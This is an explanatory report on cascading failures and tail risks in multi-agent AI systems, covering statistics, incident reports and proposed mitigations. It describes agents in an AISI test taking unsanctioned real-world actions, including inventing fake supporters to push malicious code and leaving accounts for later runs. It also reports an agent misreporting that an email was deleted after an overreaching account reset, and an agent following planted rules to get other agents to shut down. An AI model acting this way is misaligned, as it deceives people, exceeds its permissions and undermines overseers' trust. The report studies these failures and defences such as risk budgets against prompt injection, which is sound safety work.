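The test conditions also make the incident limited evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the monitors that read agents' written reasoning did not run on these tests. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring, while OpenAI says only that it had not extended its public products' safeguards to all internal tests. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency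 to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

### Leftovers from an earlier run

Agents can influence one another without running at the same time. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

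In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several supporters and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused. This was mainly the work of a single agent.

One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and instructions for using accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. According to AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of 35. If some of those nine runs used what an earlier run had left behind, the nine failures are not independent, and the 21% may overstate how often an agent would start taking such actions on its own.

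AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Mythos 5 also reached a truce in 98% of Anthropic's runs, so making peace with other agents evidently did not prevent it from deceiving people outside the test.

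### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports both loops on a small scale, alongside many ordinary mistakes. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and almost unlimited control of their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often they occur. A later version of the paper acknowledges that the set-up did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents.

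The longest loop began when a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The instructions included no stopping point, and the agents continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. The waste was small, since Xie and colleagues' strictest checking method used a similar number of tokens for a single usable result. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested.

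An earlier exchange looked like a loop and alarmed the owner so much that he shut Flux down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. On another occasion, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its code to compare the two. It recovered after about six minutes. A single agent can also get stuck in a loop. One kept answering the same emails because it had no instruction to skip those it had already answered.

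Ash made the most drastic mistake. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, and the researcher approved. Ash then reported success, but it had only disabled its own access, and the email was still on the provider's server.

After Ash wrote about the episode on a social network for agents, an agent outside the laboratory accused Ash of stealing a password and put it on an "arrests" list. Nothing followed, but a misreading like this could start a conflict loop. In a later test, Ash followed planted rules to make other agents shut down. It tried to persuade Flux to shut down and shared the rules with another agent without being asked.

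Agents also influenced each other for the better. When one of the two Claude agents complied with a researcher's requests, the other warned that the researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a joint safety policy.

### What the failures cost

Some of these failures caused known losses of service, time or computing, but published accounts rarely give a monetary figure.

| Failure | Agents involved | Known cost |
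| --- | --- | --- |
| Outage of OpenAI's package service | Many, using the same service | Service down from July 4, rebuilt by July 8 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700, working together | Exposure of some private data; delays to OpenAI's training |
| AISI incident | Mainly one; later agents reused its accounts | All related tests stopped |
| Conversation between Ash and Flux | Two | About 60,000 tokens |
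| Ash's email reset | One | Owner had to reinstall the email software |
| Repeated replies to the same emails | One | Several days of revising the instructions |

The outage resembles the overloaded job queue in Anthropic's experiment. The attack was probably the most expensive of the six. OpenAI paused some training to improve security. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI describes the cost as significant but gives no figure, and says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

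All six cases come from research or testing. They show that interacting agents can cause real disruption, but they cannot be used to estimate the losses a firm using such agents should expect.

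## How rare and how large the worst failures are

The incidents at OpenAI and AISI can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the similar groups of agents that ran without trouble. Researchers have modelled how cascades grow and measured their sizes in experiments, but the largest experiment counted the agents' messages and decisions rather than losses.

### When one event triggers others

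The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. One event, such as a false claim, triggers a random number of further events, and each of those triggers more in the same way. Let m be the average number that each event triggers. The first event then triggers m others on average, those trigger m², and the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. With m = 0.9, the average cascade has 10 events, and with m = 0.99 it has 100. A 10% increase in how readily events trigger others therefore makes the average cascade ten times as large.

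The table assumes that the number of events each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for independent chance events.

| m | Average size | Median size | 100 events or more | 1,000 events or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 100 billion | Practically never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | Infinite | 2 | 8.0% | 2.5% |

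The median cascade has two events whether m is 0.9 or 1, so typical cascades reveal almost nothing about the worst ones.

At m = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law. The probability of a cascade with n events is roughly proportional to n^(−3/2), so doubling the size divides the probability by about 2.8 at any size. Below m = 1, the same curve holds up to a cut-off and then falls exponentially, as *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains for failures that spread through an electricity network. The cut-off is at about 190 events when m is 0.9 and about 20,000 when m is 0.99. Above m = 1, some cascades stop only when they run out of agents, money or time. At m = 1.1, about 18% do. In the infection model of Xie and colleagues, which has the same threshold, a false claim spreads to more and more agents if each believer convinces more than one other agent before dropping it.

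One can estimate m without waiting for a disaster. Every event except the first in each cascade has a trigger, so if 1,000 cascades contain 10,000 events in total, 9,000 of them were triggered and m is about 9,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.9. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) uses this approach for power cuts, because estimating the model's parameters takes much less data than estimating the distribution of total sizes directly. It also covers several kinds of event, with a separate average for each pair of kinds.

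The estimate becomes unreliable near the threshold, however. The average cascade has 50 events if m is 0.98 and 200 if m is 0.995, and a small sample can't distinguish between those values of m. The model also assumes that m stays constant throughout a cascade. In the Beer Game it probably rises as backlogs grow, and in a team with a good orchestrator it might fall.

### Cascades among 8 to 512 agents

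*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) measured cascade sizes in about 98,000 runs. Teams of 8 to 512 agents, connected in seven different topologies, worked on about 400 tasks in question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. In the main experiments, all agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each run lasted 20 steps.

The software logged each time an agent handed out a subtask, revised a claim, contradicted one or merged several into one. A claim is any intermediate output, and a cascade is everything that traces back to the same first claim. For example, a cascade has size five if one agent proposes a line of reasoning, a second revises it, a third objects, a fourth refines the revision, and a fifth merges the previous three contributions into an answer.

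| Measure | What it counts | Exponent | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation cascade | Events in the tree of subtasks below one delegation | 2.28 | 118 |
| Revision wave | Successive revisions of a claim | 2.41 | 74 |
| Contradiction burst | Agents that contradict the same claim | 2.16 | 83 |
| Merge fan-in | Claims that one merge combines | 2.71 | 33 |
| Total cognitive effort | All events downstream of a first claim | 2.22 | 1,320 |

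The headline figure of 1.5 million events is the sum of all five measures, so a single delegation can count twice, once in a delegation cascade and once in the total effort.

To each measure, Venkatesh and Cui fitted a truncated power law, in which the probability of size x is proportional to

x^(−α) × e^(−x/c)

Here α (alpha) is the exponent and c is the cut-off, the size above which cascades quickly become rarer. A lower α means more large cascades. The fit covers only sizes above a minimum, which ranges from 3 to 8 depending on the measure. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cut-off to limits on how much the agents can read, write and do.

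The paper states that the exponents lie between 2 and 3 across tasks and topologies. The pooled exponents in the table do, but those for some individual combinations fall outside that range. The lowest is 1.82, for contradictions on planning tasks in a mesh, and the highest is 3.07, for merges on question answering in a chain.

The exponents for the separate combinations are also suspiciously regular. For every measure and topology in that table, the exponent for question answering is exactly 0.18 above the one for coding, while those for reasoning and planning are exactly 0.12 and 0.22 below it. The gaps between topologies are also constant. Sixty-four separate fits to noisy data would not produce gaps that match to the second decimal place, so the values seem to come from a formula or a smoothed model, although the caption describes each one as a fit. Without an explanation, the table is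 poor evidence that planning tasks or meshes produce heavier tails.

### What the exponent implies

Mark Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a power law with exponent α and no cut-off has a finite mean only if α is above 2. The mean is then (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2) times the minimum size. The variance is finite only if α is above 3. If cascade sizes follow this law, the largest of n cascades typically grows in proportion to n^(1/(α − 1)).

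| Exponent | Mean | Variance | Typical largest, with ten times as many cascades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.82 | Infinite | Infinite | 17 times as large |
| 2.22 | 5.5 times the minimum | Infinite | 6.6 times as large |
| 2.71 | 2.4 times the minimum | Infinite | 3.8 times as large |
| 3.07 | 1.9 times the minimum | Finite | 3.0 times as large |

If cascade sizes have an infinite mean, a sample's average never settles as more cascades are added, because eventually one is large enough to pull it up again. If the variance is infinite, the standard deviation doesn't settle either, so a coefficient of variation from 30 runs would be a poor guide to the next 30. With an exponent of 2.22, among cascades above the minimum size, the largest 1% would contain 44% of the events.

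A cut-off makes both the mean and the variance finite. For total effort, the fitted exponent and minimum imply a mean of 44 events without a cut-off and 17 with the cut-off of 57 that Venkatesh and Cui report. The cut-off has an even greater effect on the largest cascade. Among the 123,400 cascades that the fit covers, the expected largest size is about 120,000 without the cut-off and about 325 with it. The actual largest was 1,320.

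So a cut-off of some kind clearly exists, but the fitted one badly underestimates the far tail. Under the fitted curve, the expected worst case would be about a quarter of the real one, and the chance of seeing even one cascade of 1,320 events would be less than one in 100 million. The fit is probably this far off because it pools teams of 8 agents with teams of 512, and no single cut-off suits both.

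### Does the worst case grow with the number of agents?

The largest cascade grew with team size. Venkatesh and Cui report that, for total effort, its size rose in proportion to N^0.85, where N is the number of agents. By that formula, it was about 34 times as large with 512 agents as with 8, though the paper's text says nearly two orders of magnitude, or almost 100 times. The largest merge grew only about sixfold.

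Venkatesh and Cui argue that 0.85 is close to the theoretical value, 1 ÷ (2.22 − 1) = 0.82. But Newman's formula uses the number of cascades in a sample, whereas N is the number of agents. The formula also assumes a pure power law, which they reject. With a fixed cut-off, the largest cascade would grow much more slowly, so the match may be a coincidence.

The researchers also gave larger teams more tasks, to keep all the agents busy. Their formula gives 5 tasks for 8 agents and 105 for 512. More tasks lead to more cascades, and so to more chances of a very large one. If the number of cascades also rose 21-fold and their sizes followed a pure power law, the largest would be about 12 times as large, even if the extra agents had no effect on each other. An experiment that gave 8 agents and 512 agents the same tasks would separate the effect of team size from the effect of having more tasks.

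The cause of extreme cascades matters to a firm deciding how to split up its work. If they come from the amount of work, ten teams of 50 agents would run about the same risk as one team of 500. Smaller teams would be safer if the cascades come from the number of agents that can react to one another.

### Other curves that might fit

Many distributions that are not power laws look like them. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets and found it "extremely difficult" to tell a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. City populations and deaths in wars, for example, fit either. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) compared how well the two distributions fit the number of links per node in a large collection of networks, and the log-normal fit at least as well as the power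 law in 88% of cases.

Venkatesh and Cui found that a truncated power law fit better than both a log-normal and a pure power law on all five measures. The improvement over the pure power law means little by itself, because the truncated version includes the pure one as a special case and so can't fit worse. The comparison with the log-normal is more informative, but such tests normally assume independent observations, and here each run produced several cascades, with the same agents working on related tasks. Gerlach and Altmann (2019) show in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* that such correlations distort the results, and that allowing for them widens the uncertainty about the exponent.

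The power law also covers a range so short that several formulas can fit the same curve. The pooled fit for delegation cascades starts at size 5, and the highest cut-off for any combination of task and topology is 61. For merges on question answering in a chain, the cut-off is 4, just above the pooled minimum of 3.

The choice of formula barely changes estimates within the range of the data, but it changes estimates beyond that range much more. For example, if one loss in 10 exceeds $10 and one in 100 exceeds $100, a power law with an exponent of 2 and a log-normal can both fit these figures exactly.

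| Share of losses | Power law: loss above | Log-normal: loss above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $540 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $2,150 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $21,000 |

Both tails are heavy by any ordinary standard, yet their one-in-a-million losses differ by a factor of almost 50.

### From large cascades to large losses

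A large cascade isn't necessarily a failure. Delegations, revisions and objections are how a team solves a hard problem, and Venkatesh and Cui themselves call large cascades essential for exploring complex tasks. Their comparison of models even points the opposite way from what one might fear:

| Model | Exponent for total effort | Largest cascade | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.22 | 1,320 | 48% |
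| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.27 | 1,035 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.34 | 1,012 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.74 | 440 | 27% |

The models with the heaviest tails solved the most tasks, presumably because a weak model can't keep a long discussion going.

Within a model, runs with very intense activity do fail more often. In the most intense group of runs, 68% failed, compared with 52% of GPT-4o mini's runs overall. The largest cascades also contained more objections and proportionally fewer merges, which made up 19% of events in the median cascade but 8% in the top 1%, so the agents kept opening disagreements that nobody resolved. Difficult tasks could cause both the long arguments and the failures, but forcing agents to merge their work at such moments raised success rates, which suggests that the arguments cause some of the failures.

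Even so, a task can fail without doing much harm. A cascade of 1,320 messages might waste a few dollars' worth of computing, while one agent destroyed its access to its own account with a single email reset. Estimating the loss from a cascade's size would require knowing how much harm each event does, which varies far more for real actions than for messages.

Computing cost is one loss that researchers can measure directly, and it varies widely across tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that for one combination of model and software on coding tasks, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of the tokens, and nearly all the tokens went to failed attempts. Mean token use exceeded the median in 89 of the 90 combinations with complete data.

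Costs vary much less when agents repeat the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive of four attempts at a coding problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a typical spread of a factor of 1.34, which would put about two thirds of attempts between 75% and 134% of the usual cost. The paper also cites a study in which identical attempts differed by up to a factor of 30. These studies measure only what agents spend on their own work, not any damage they do to one another or to outsiders.

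### Errors on long tasks

In *World Model Science* (released in September 2026 for the May 2027 AAMAS conference), Song and Cai (2027) tracked how far an agent's picture of its task had drifted from the truth, which comes closer to measuring failure. The settings included puzzles, customer service and household simulations. Each run had a single agent, so the study provides no direct evidence about cascades between agents, but it does show how errors build up within one agent.

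An avalanche here is an unbroken series of steps in which the agent's error stays above a threshold, and its size is the sum of the errors over those steps. In the customer service tasks, errors came in longer bursts than they would if each step had the same independent chance of going wrong.

Such bursts can occur when one error makes another more likely at the next step. Suppose an agent is wrong at 5% of steps. If errors are independent, the chance that a burst lasts at least ten steps once it has begun is about two in a trillion. If each error instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, that chance is 39%, even when the agent is still wrong at only 5% of steps overall. Song and Cai found that a model of this type, which produces long bursts without any power law, explained more of the bursts than independent errors did.

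A log-normal and a truncated power law both fitted the avalanche sizes in customer service better than a pure power law did. The tail was heavy but bounded. In the puzzles, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the tasks got longer. Part of this growth follows from task length alone, because each step can add at most about 1 to the total. An avalanche of 490 requires roughly 490 wrong steps in a row, so it can't happen in a 64-step task.

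Errors also spread further when steps depended on one another. The average divergence in the puzzles rose from 0.12 to 1.9 when the depth of dependencies increased from one to two, then stayed at about 1.9 at depths of four, six and eight.

Collapses were hard to predict outside artificial conditions. When the researchers deliberately put an agent under stress, the amount of stress predicted collapse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Stress that arose naturally early in a customer service task predicted later failure with a score of 0.616, and the task's difficulty predicted it about as well. The researchers mention power-law behaviour in the abstract, but they conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime, in which agents would generally operate at something like m = 1.

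### What thirty clean runs can rule out

The most direct way to learn how often a system fails is to run it many times. If each run has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 30 and p = 9.5%, that chance is still 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, thirty clean runs rule out only disaster rates above about 9.5%.

A good approximation for the highest rate that n clean runs leave open is

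ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean runs | Highest disaster rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it takes about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure. For a 25-week Beer Game with four agents, 3,000 runs mean 300,000 orders, which is affordable with a small model. That many runs are usually too expensive when agents spend days on a software project in each one.

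*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a clean record puts an upper limit on the overall risk only when combined with a model of what failures cost. A disaster that strikes one run in 1,000 and costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary run roughly doubles the average cost. Most tests of a few hundred runs would miss it.

These calculations also require the test runs to be independent and to resemble real use. Thirty runs on the same afternoon may all depend on one version of a model and one provider's servers.

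### The worst of thirty Beer Games

The highest cost in the 30 GPT-5 mini runs by Long and colleagues was 8,644, but later runs could cost more. If the runs are independent, each of 31 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the next run has a 1 in 31 chance of setting a new record. Over the next 100 runs, the chance that at least one costs more than 8,644 is 100 ÷ 130, or 77%. The chances of a new record are the same for any shape of distribution and for the other two models.

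How much worse such a run would be depends on the shape of the cost distribution's tail. The mean and standard deviation of the 30 costs are consistent with a bell curve, and somewhat more so with a log-normal. They don't require a power law, but they don't rule out one that starts beyond the worst run so far. The table gives the cost that one in 1,000 GPT-5 mini runs would exceed under each distribution.

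| Assumed tail | Cost that 1 run in 1,000 exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 9,400 |
| Log-normal | 13,500 |
| Power law with an exponent of 2.22 above 8,644 | 150,000 |

I use the exponent from Venkatesh and Cui's cascades only to show how wide the range is, because there is no reason to think that Beer Game costs share it. Still, a cost of 150,000 isn't absurd, since the human run that Long and colleagues excluded cost 208,920. The evidence for a long upper tail in agents' costs is therefore weaker than the phrase "tail risk" suggests, but stronger than the evidence against one.

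Small samples can also give a misleading picture of ordinary behaviour. In *MANGO Arena*, the supplier's order swings changed by up to a factor of 17 in reruns.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Two methods need fewer runs because they make failures more common in the test and then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why this is necessary. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply. With 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

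One method, importance sampling, alters a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. It then weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful reply, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. The method matched the accuracy of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

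The weights would be harder to use for a team of agents. Each run of the Beer Game involves 100 orders, and the weights for all of them have to be multiplied together, so a few runs would dominate the estimate.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and devote more of the samples to partial replies that seem to be heading for a failure. The same approach might work for a simulated supply chain. A researcher could pause 1,000 games in week 10, make several copies of the few with the largest backlogs, and divide each game's weight among its copies. Neither study tested its method on interacting agents.

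### Extrapolating beyond the data

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the probability of events rarer than any in the sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of curve, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution. One can then fit such a curve to the most extreme observations and extend it to rarer events.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted how often a model would give dangerous information once it had many users. For each request, they measured the probability p of a harmful reply. They converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. On that line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the highest score by the same amount.

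Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful replies, but its results could still be used to estimate the risk across many more requests.

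Jones and colleagues made such forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a log-normal curve fitted to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. For safety, overestimating is usually better than underestimating.

But the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method often works well, but a user can't tell in advance which forecasts will be useless.

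One reason is that only ten observations determine the line, so a different set of requests can change its slope. With 30 Beer Game runs, the top ten would be a third of the data, too large a share to represent the tail. Extrapolation also assumes that real use resembles the test. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

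The forecast can be too high if losses have a limit beyond the range of the data. For example, a firm whose software caps every order can't suffer the losses that a straight line predicts above the cap.

Extrapolating from ordinary failures is most dangerous when the worst failures have a different cause. The 30 agents in the earlier example usually fail independently, but a shared fault makes them all fail together on 0.2% of days. A 100-day test has an 82% chance of including no such day. It would then show only small, scattered failures, and a curve fitted to them would not reveal the shared fault.

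## What makes costly failures rarer or smaller

A firm can reduce its tail risk without knowing how large that risk is. Software that blocks every order above a fixed limit makes the largest losses impossible. Other remedies, which change how agents decide or stop them once something has gone wrong, only make large losses less likely. Researchers have measured very few of these remedies' effects on both the average run and the worst run.

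### Spending limits

Long and colleagues gave each Beer Game agent a fixed budget for the whole game, set at twice total customer demand, and the software refused any order the agent couldn't pay for. Customers buy 184 cases in a 25-week game, so if each case costs one unit of budget, an agent can order at most 368.

| Model | Weeks | No limit | Spending limit | Limit, and agents know current customer demand |
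| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 7,093 | 4,351 (−39%) | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2,080 | 1,235 (−41%) | 1,063 (−49%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 2,142 | 1,608 (−25%) | 1,596 (−25%) |
| Small Qwen model | 20 | 728 | 708 (−3%) | 652 (−10%) |
| Small Qwen model | 25 | 1,585 | about 1,240 (−22%) | – |

The 3% could easily be due to chance. The limit probably helped Qwen more in the longer game because Qwen's costs rise steeply after week 20, leaving more for a limit to prevent.

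In the 25-week game, the limit also cut Qwen's coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%, and the highest cost in 30 runs fell by 45%, from 2,847 to about 1,570. For Llama 4 Maverick, the coefficient of variation fell from 46% to 37% in the 20-week game. Its mean cost fell too, so its standard deviation more than halved. Long and colleagues give worst-case costs with a limit only for Qwen, so the evidence on the tail comes from one model and 30 runs.

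The limit also caps the cost of any run. In a 20-week game, each agent can order at most 288 cases. The four agents together can then owe at most 1,008 cases and hold at most about 400, so the total cost can't exceed roughly 24,000. That is far above the cost of an ordinary run, but far below the 208,920 cost of the human game.

The researchers could set the limit at twice total demand because they had chosen the demand themselves. A firm that expected customers to keep buying 4 cases a week for 25 weeks would have set the limit at 200 cases, barely above the 184 that customers actually bought. If demand had jumped to 12 cases a week instead of 8, customers would have wanted 268 cases, and the firm's limit would have caused shortages however well the agents played.

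A cap on total orders can block the right response to a real shock. If a supplier is about to close for two months, ordering two months' supply at once may be sensible, but the software can't distinguish that order from panic. The cap also does little to control timing, since an agent could order 300 cases in a single week and stay within its budget. Capping each order would prevent that, but it doesn't make agents order steadily. In *MANGO Arena*, no company could order more than 60 units at once, and the models still amplified demand strongly.

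Some of the benefit may come from agents knowing their budget rather than from its enforcement. The prompt has a field for the budget, so the agents could probably see it. An agent with 368 units to spend over 25 weeks can work out that it should order fewer than 15 cases a week on average.

### Training one model for all four roles

Long and colleagues also retrained the small Qwen model on simulated supply chains. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that judges each decision by comparing it with the decision made at the same point in other games. It works as follows:

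1. Four agents, all running on the current model, play a group of complete games.
2. Each order earns a reward, which is minus the cost that the agent who placed it incurs from that week to the end of the game.
3. The software compares this reward with those that the same role earned in the same week of the other games.
4. It adjusts the model so that orders with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards become less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.
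5. The agents play a new group of games with the adjusted model.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group + a tiny constant)

The constant only prevents division by zero. Suppose a group has four games, and the wholesaler orders different amounts in week 6:

| Game | Order in week 6 | Wholesaler's cost from week 6 on | Reward | Advantage |
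| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 60 | −60 | +1.07 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | −80 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 12 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 160 | −160 | −1.60 |

The mean reward is −100 and the standard deviation is 37.4. Training makes the order for 8 cases more likely and the order for 20 much less likely. An order can receive undeserved credit, since the cost also depends on what the other agents do and on the wholesaler's own later orders. These errors should mostly average out over many games. Demand adds more noise because each training game had its own randomly drawn average demand, and a good order can look bad if customers happened to buy more in that game.

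The table compares the results for Qwen in the standard 25-week game, with 30 runs for each version.

| Version | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training lowered the mean cost by 40% and the worst cost by 52%. The limit alone achieved most of the reduction in the worst cost, and adding it to the trained model brought only small further gains. The trained agents never ordered 100 cases or more, but an order below that threshold could still be 12 times what customers buy. They also did worse than the simple rule of passing on every order unchanged, which would cost about 554 over 25 weeks if orders and deliveries each take two weeks.

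A firm needs access to a model's parameters to train it this way, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5 mini. It also needs a simulation that resembles its real supply chain.

### Why separate training did worse than none

The researchers then trained a separate model for each of the four roles, using only that role's costs and experience. Orders varied slightly less between runs than with the untrained model, but extreme orders still occurred and the mean cost was higher.

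Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback on the whole supply chain's costs. A retailer can lower its own costs by keeping little stock and ordering in bursts, which leaves the wholesaler to handle the swings in orders. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar when a lone strong agent reduced its own costs but raised the chain's.

However, Long and colleagues got their main results with rewards based on each agent's own costs, which worked better than rewards based on the whole chain's costs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that whole-chain costs are necessary. The successful version differed in that all four roles trained a single model.

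Sharing a model could help in two ways. The model learns from four times as many decisions in each game, and it must order in a way that works in every role, including that of the supplier receiving the orders. A model trained only as the retailer never has to handle its own orders as the wholesaler. Training four separate models on the whole chain's costs would show whether the shared model or the shared feedback matters more. The answer would be useful to independent companies, which might agree to train a model together but not to be held responsible for one another's costs.

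The test game was also very simple, with demand rising once, from 4 to 8 cases, and then staying there. In training, demand had varied randomly around an average that stayed fixed within each game, so the jump was new to the model, which makes its result more impressive. But a model that had only learned to react weakly would also do well in this test. The results don't show how the trained agents would handle a second jump, a lasting fall in demand or a supplier that stops delivering. All four agents also have the same training, so a situation it didn't cover could mislead them all at once.

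### Making agents merge their work

In the largest cascades that Venkatesh and Cui recorded, agents opened disagreements faster than they settled them. Their remedy, Deficit-Triggered Integration, forces agents to merge their work when merging falls too far behind. The software keeps a running figure for each cascade:

deficit = a × tᵇ − merges so far

Here t is the number of events since the last forced merge. The values of a and b come from earlier runs with the same topology and type of task, and represent how quickly disagreement usually builds up. The threshold, also taken from earlier runs, is the average deficit at which cascades ended, plus one standard deviation.

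For example, suppose a is 0.4, b is 1, the threshold is 3 and there has been one merge so far. After 10 events, the deficit is 4 − 1 = 3, and the agents continue. After 11 events, it is 3.4, so the software pauses new work, collects the latest outputs from all open branches and has a model combine them into one statement. It then sends the statement to all agents working on that cascade and restarts the count.

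The share of tasks solved rose by 2.07% (question answering in a chain) to 12.34% (planning in a mesh). These are relative gains, so a team that solved 48% of its tasks would reach about 49% to 54%. The gains were largest where merges had lagged most, which supports the explanation. But the comparison is with teams left alone, so it doesn't show whether the timing matters or whether an extra summary at any point would help as much. The implausibly regular exponents elsewhere in the paper are another reason for caution.

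Venkatesh and Cui report that the largest cascades became smaller while the distribution kept its heavy-tailed shape, but they describe this only in graphs and words, and they didn't measure losses. A forced merge also creates a new risk, because a false statement in the summary reaches every agent at once. In tests by Yu and colleagues, errors in shared input did far more damage than errors that reached one agent.

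### A risk budget for a whole workflow

Checking each step separately can miss a series of moderately risky steps that add up to a serious risk. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, therefore give all the steps in a workflow one shared risk budget. Fixed rules and a language model score the risk of each step, for example by looking for passwords or payments to outsiders, and every step uses up part of the budget.

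Before a step goes ahead, the system generates several versions of what the agent might do, scores each for risk, and judges the step by the worst versions instead of the average. Suppose the risk budget is 20, earlier steps have used 13, and the system generates 20 versions of the next step. Eighteen score 1, one scores 5 and one scores 12. The average is 1.75, but the two worst average 8.5, which exceeds the remaining 7. The system rejects the step and has the agent try something else. After about three failed attempts, it ends the workflow with a safe standard reply.

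The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2.

| Attack | No defence | Best competing defence | Shared risk budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 77% | 64% | 45% |
| Malicious instructions in data from a tool | 49% | 46% | 30% |
| Hidden trigger that changes the agent's plan | 85% | 64% | 35% |

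Performance without an attack stayed about the same. The reductions in the first two rows are 41% and 39%, but the paper's text gives 47.95% and 70.25%, which don't follow from its averages.

When Pan and colleagues used the average risk instead of looking at the worst versions, attacks through the user's request succeeded 79% of the time, no less often than without any defence. Removing the shared budget raised their success rate to 86%.

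The most extreme risk scores also became rarer, but the system blocks steps using the same scorer that produces those scores, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence, but nearly half of the attacks in the first row still succeeded, and the tests didn't include failures that start without an attacker. Generating many versions of each step also takes more computing, and it shows what an agent might do but not what would happen as a result.

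### Making the worst case easier to forecast

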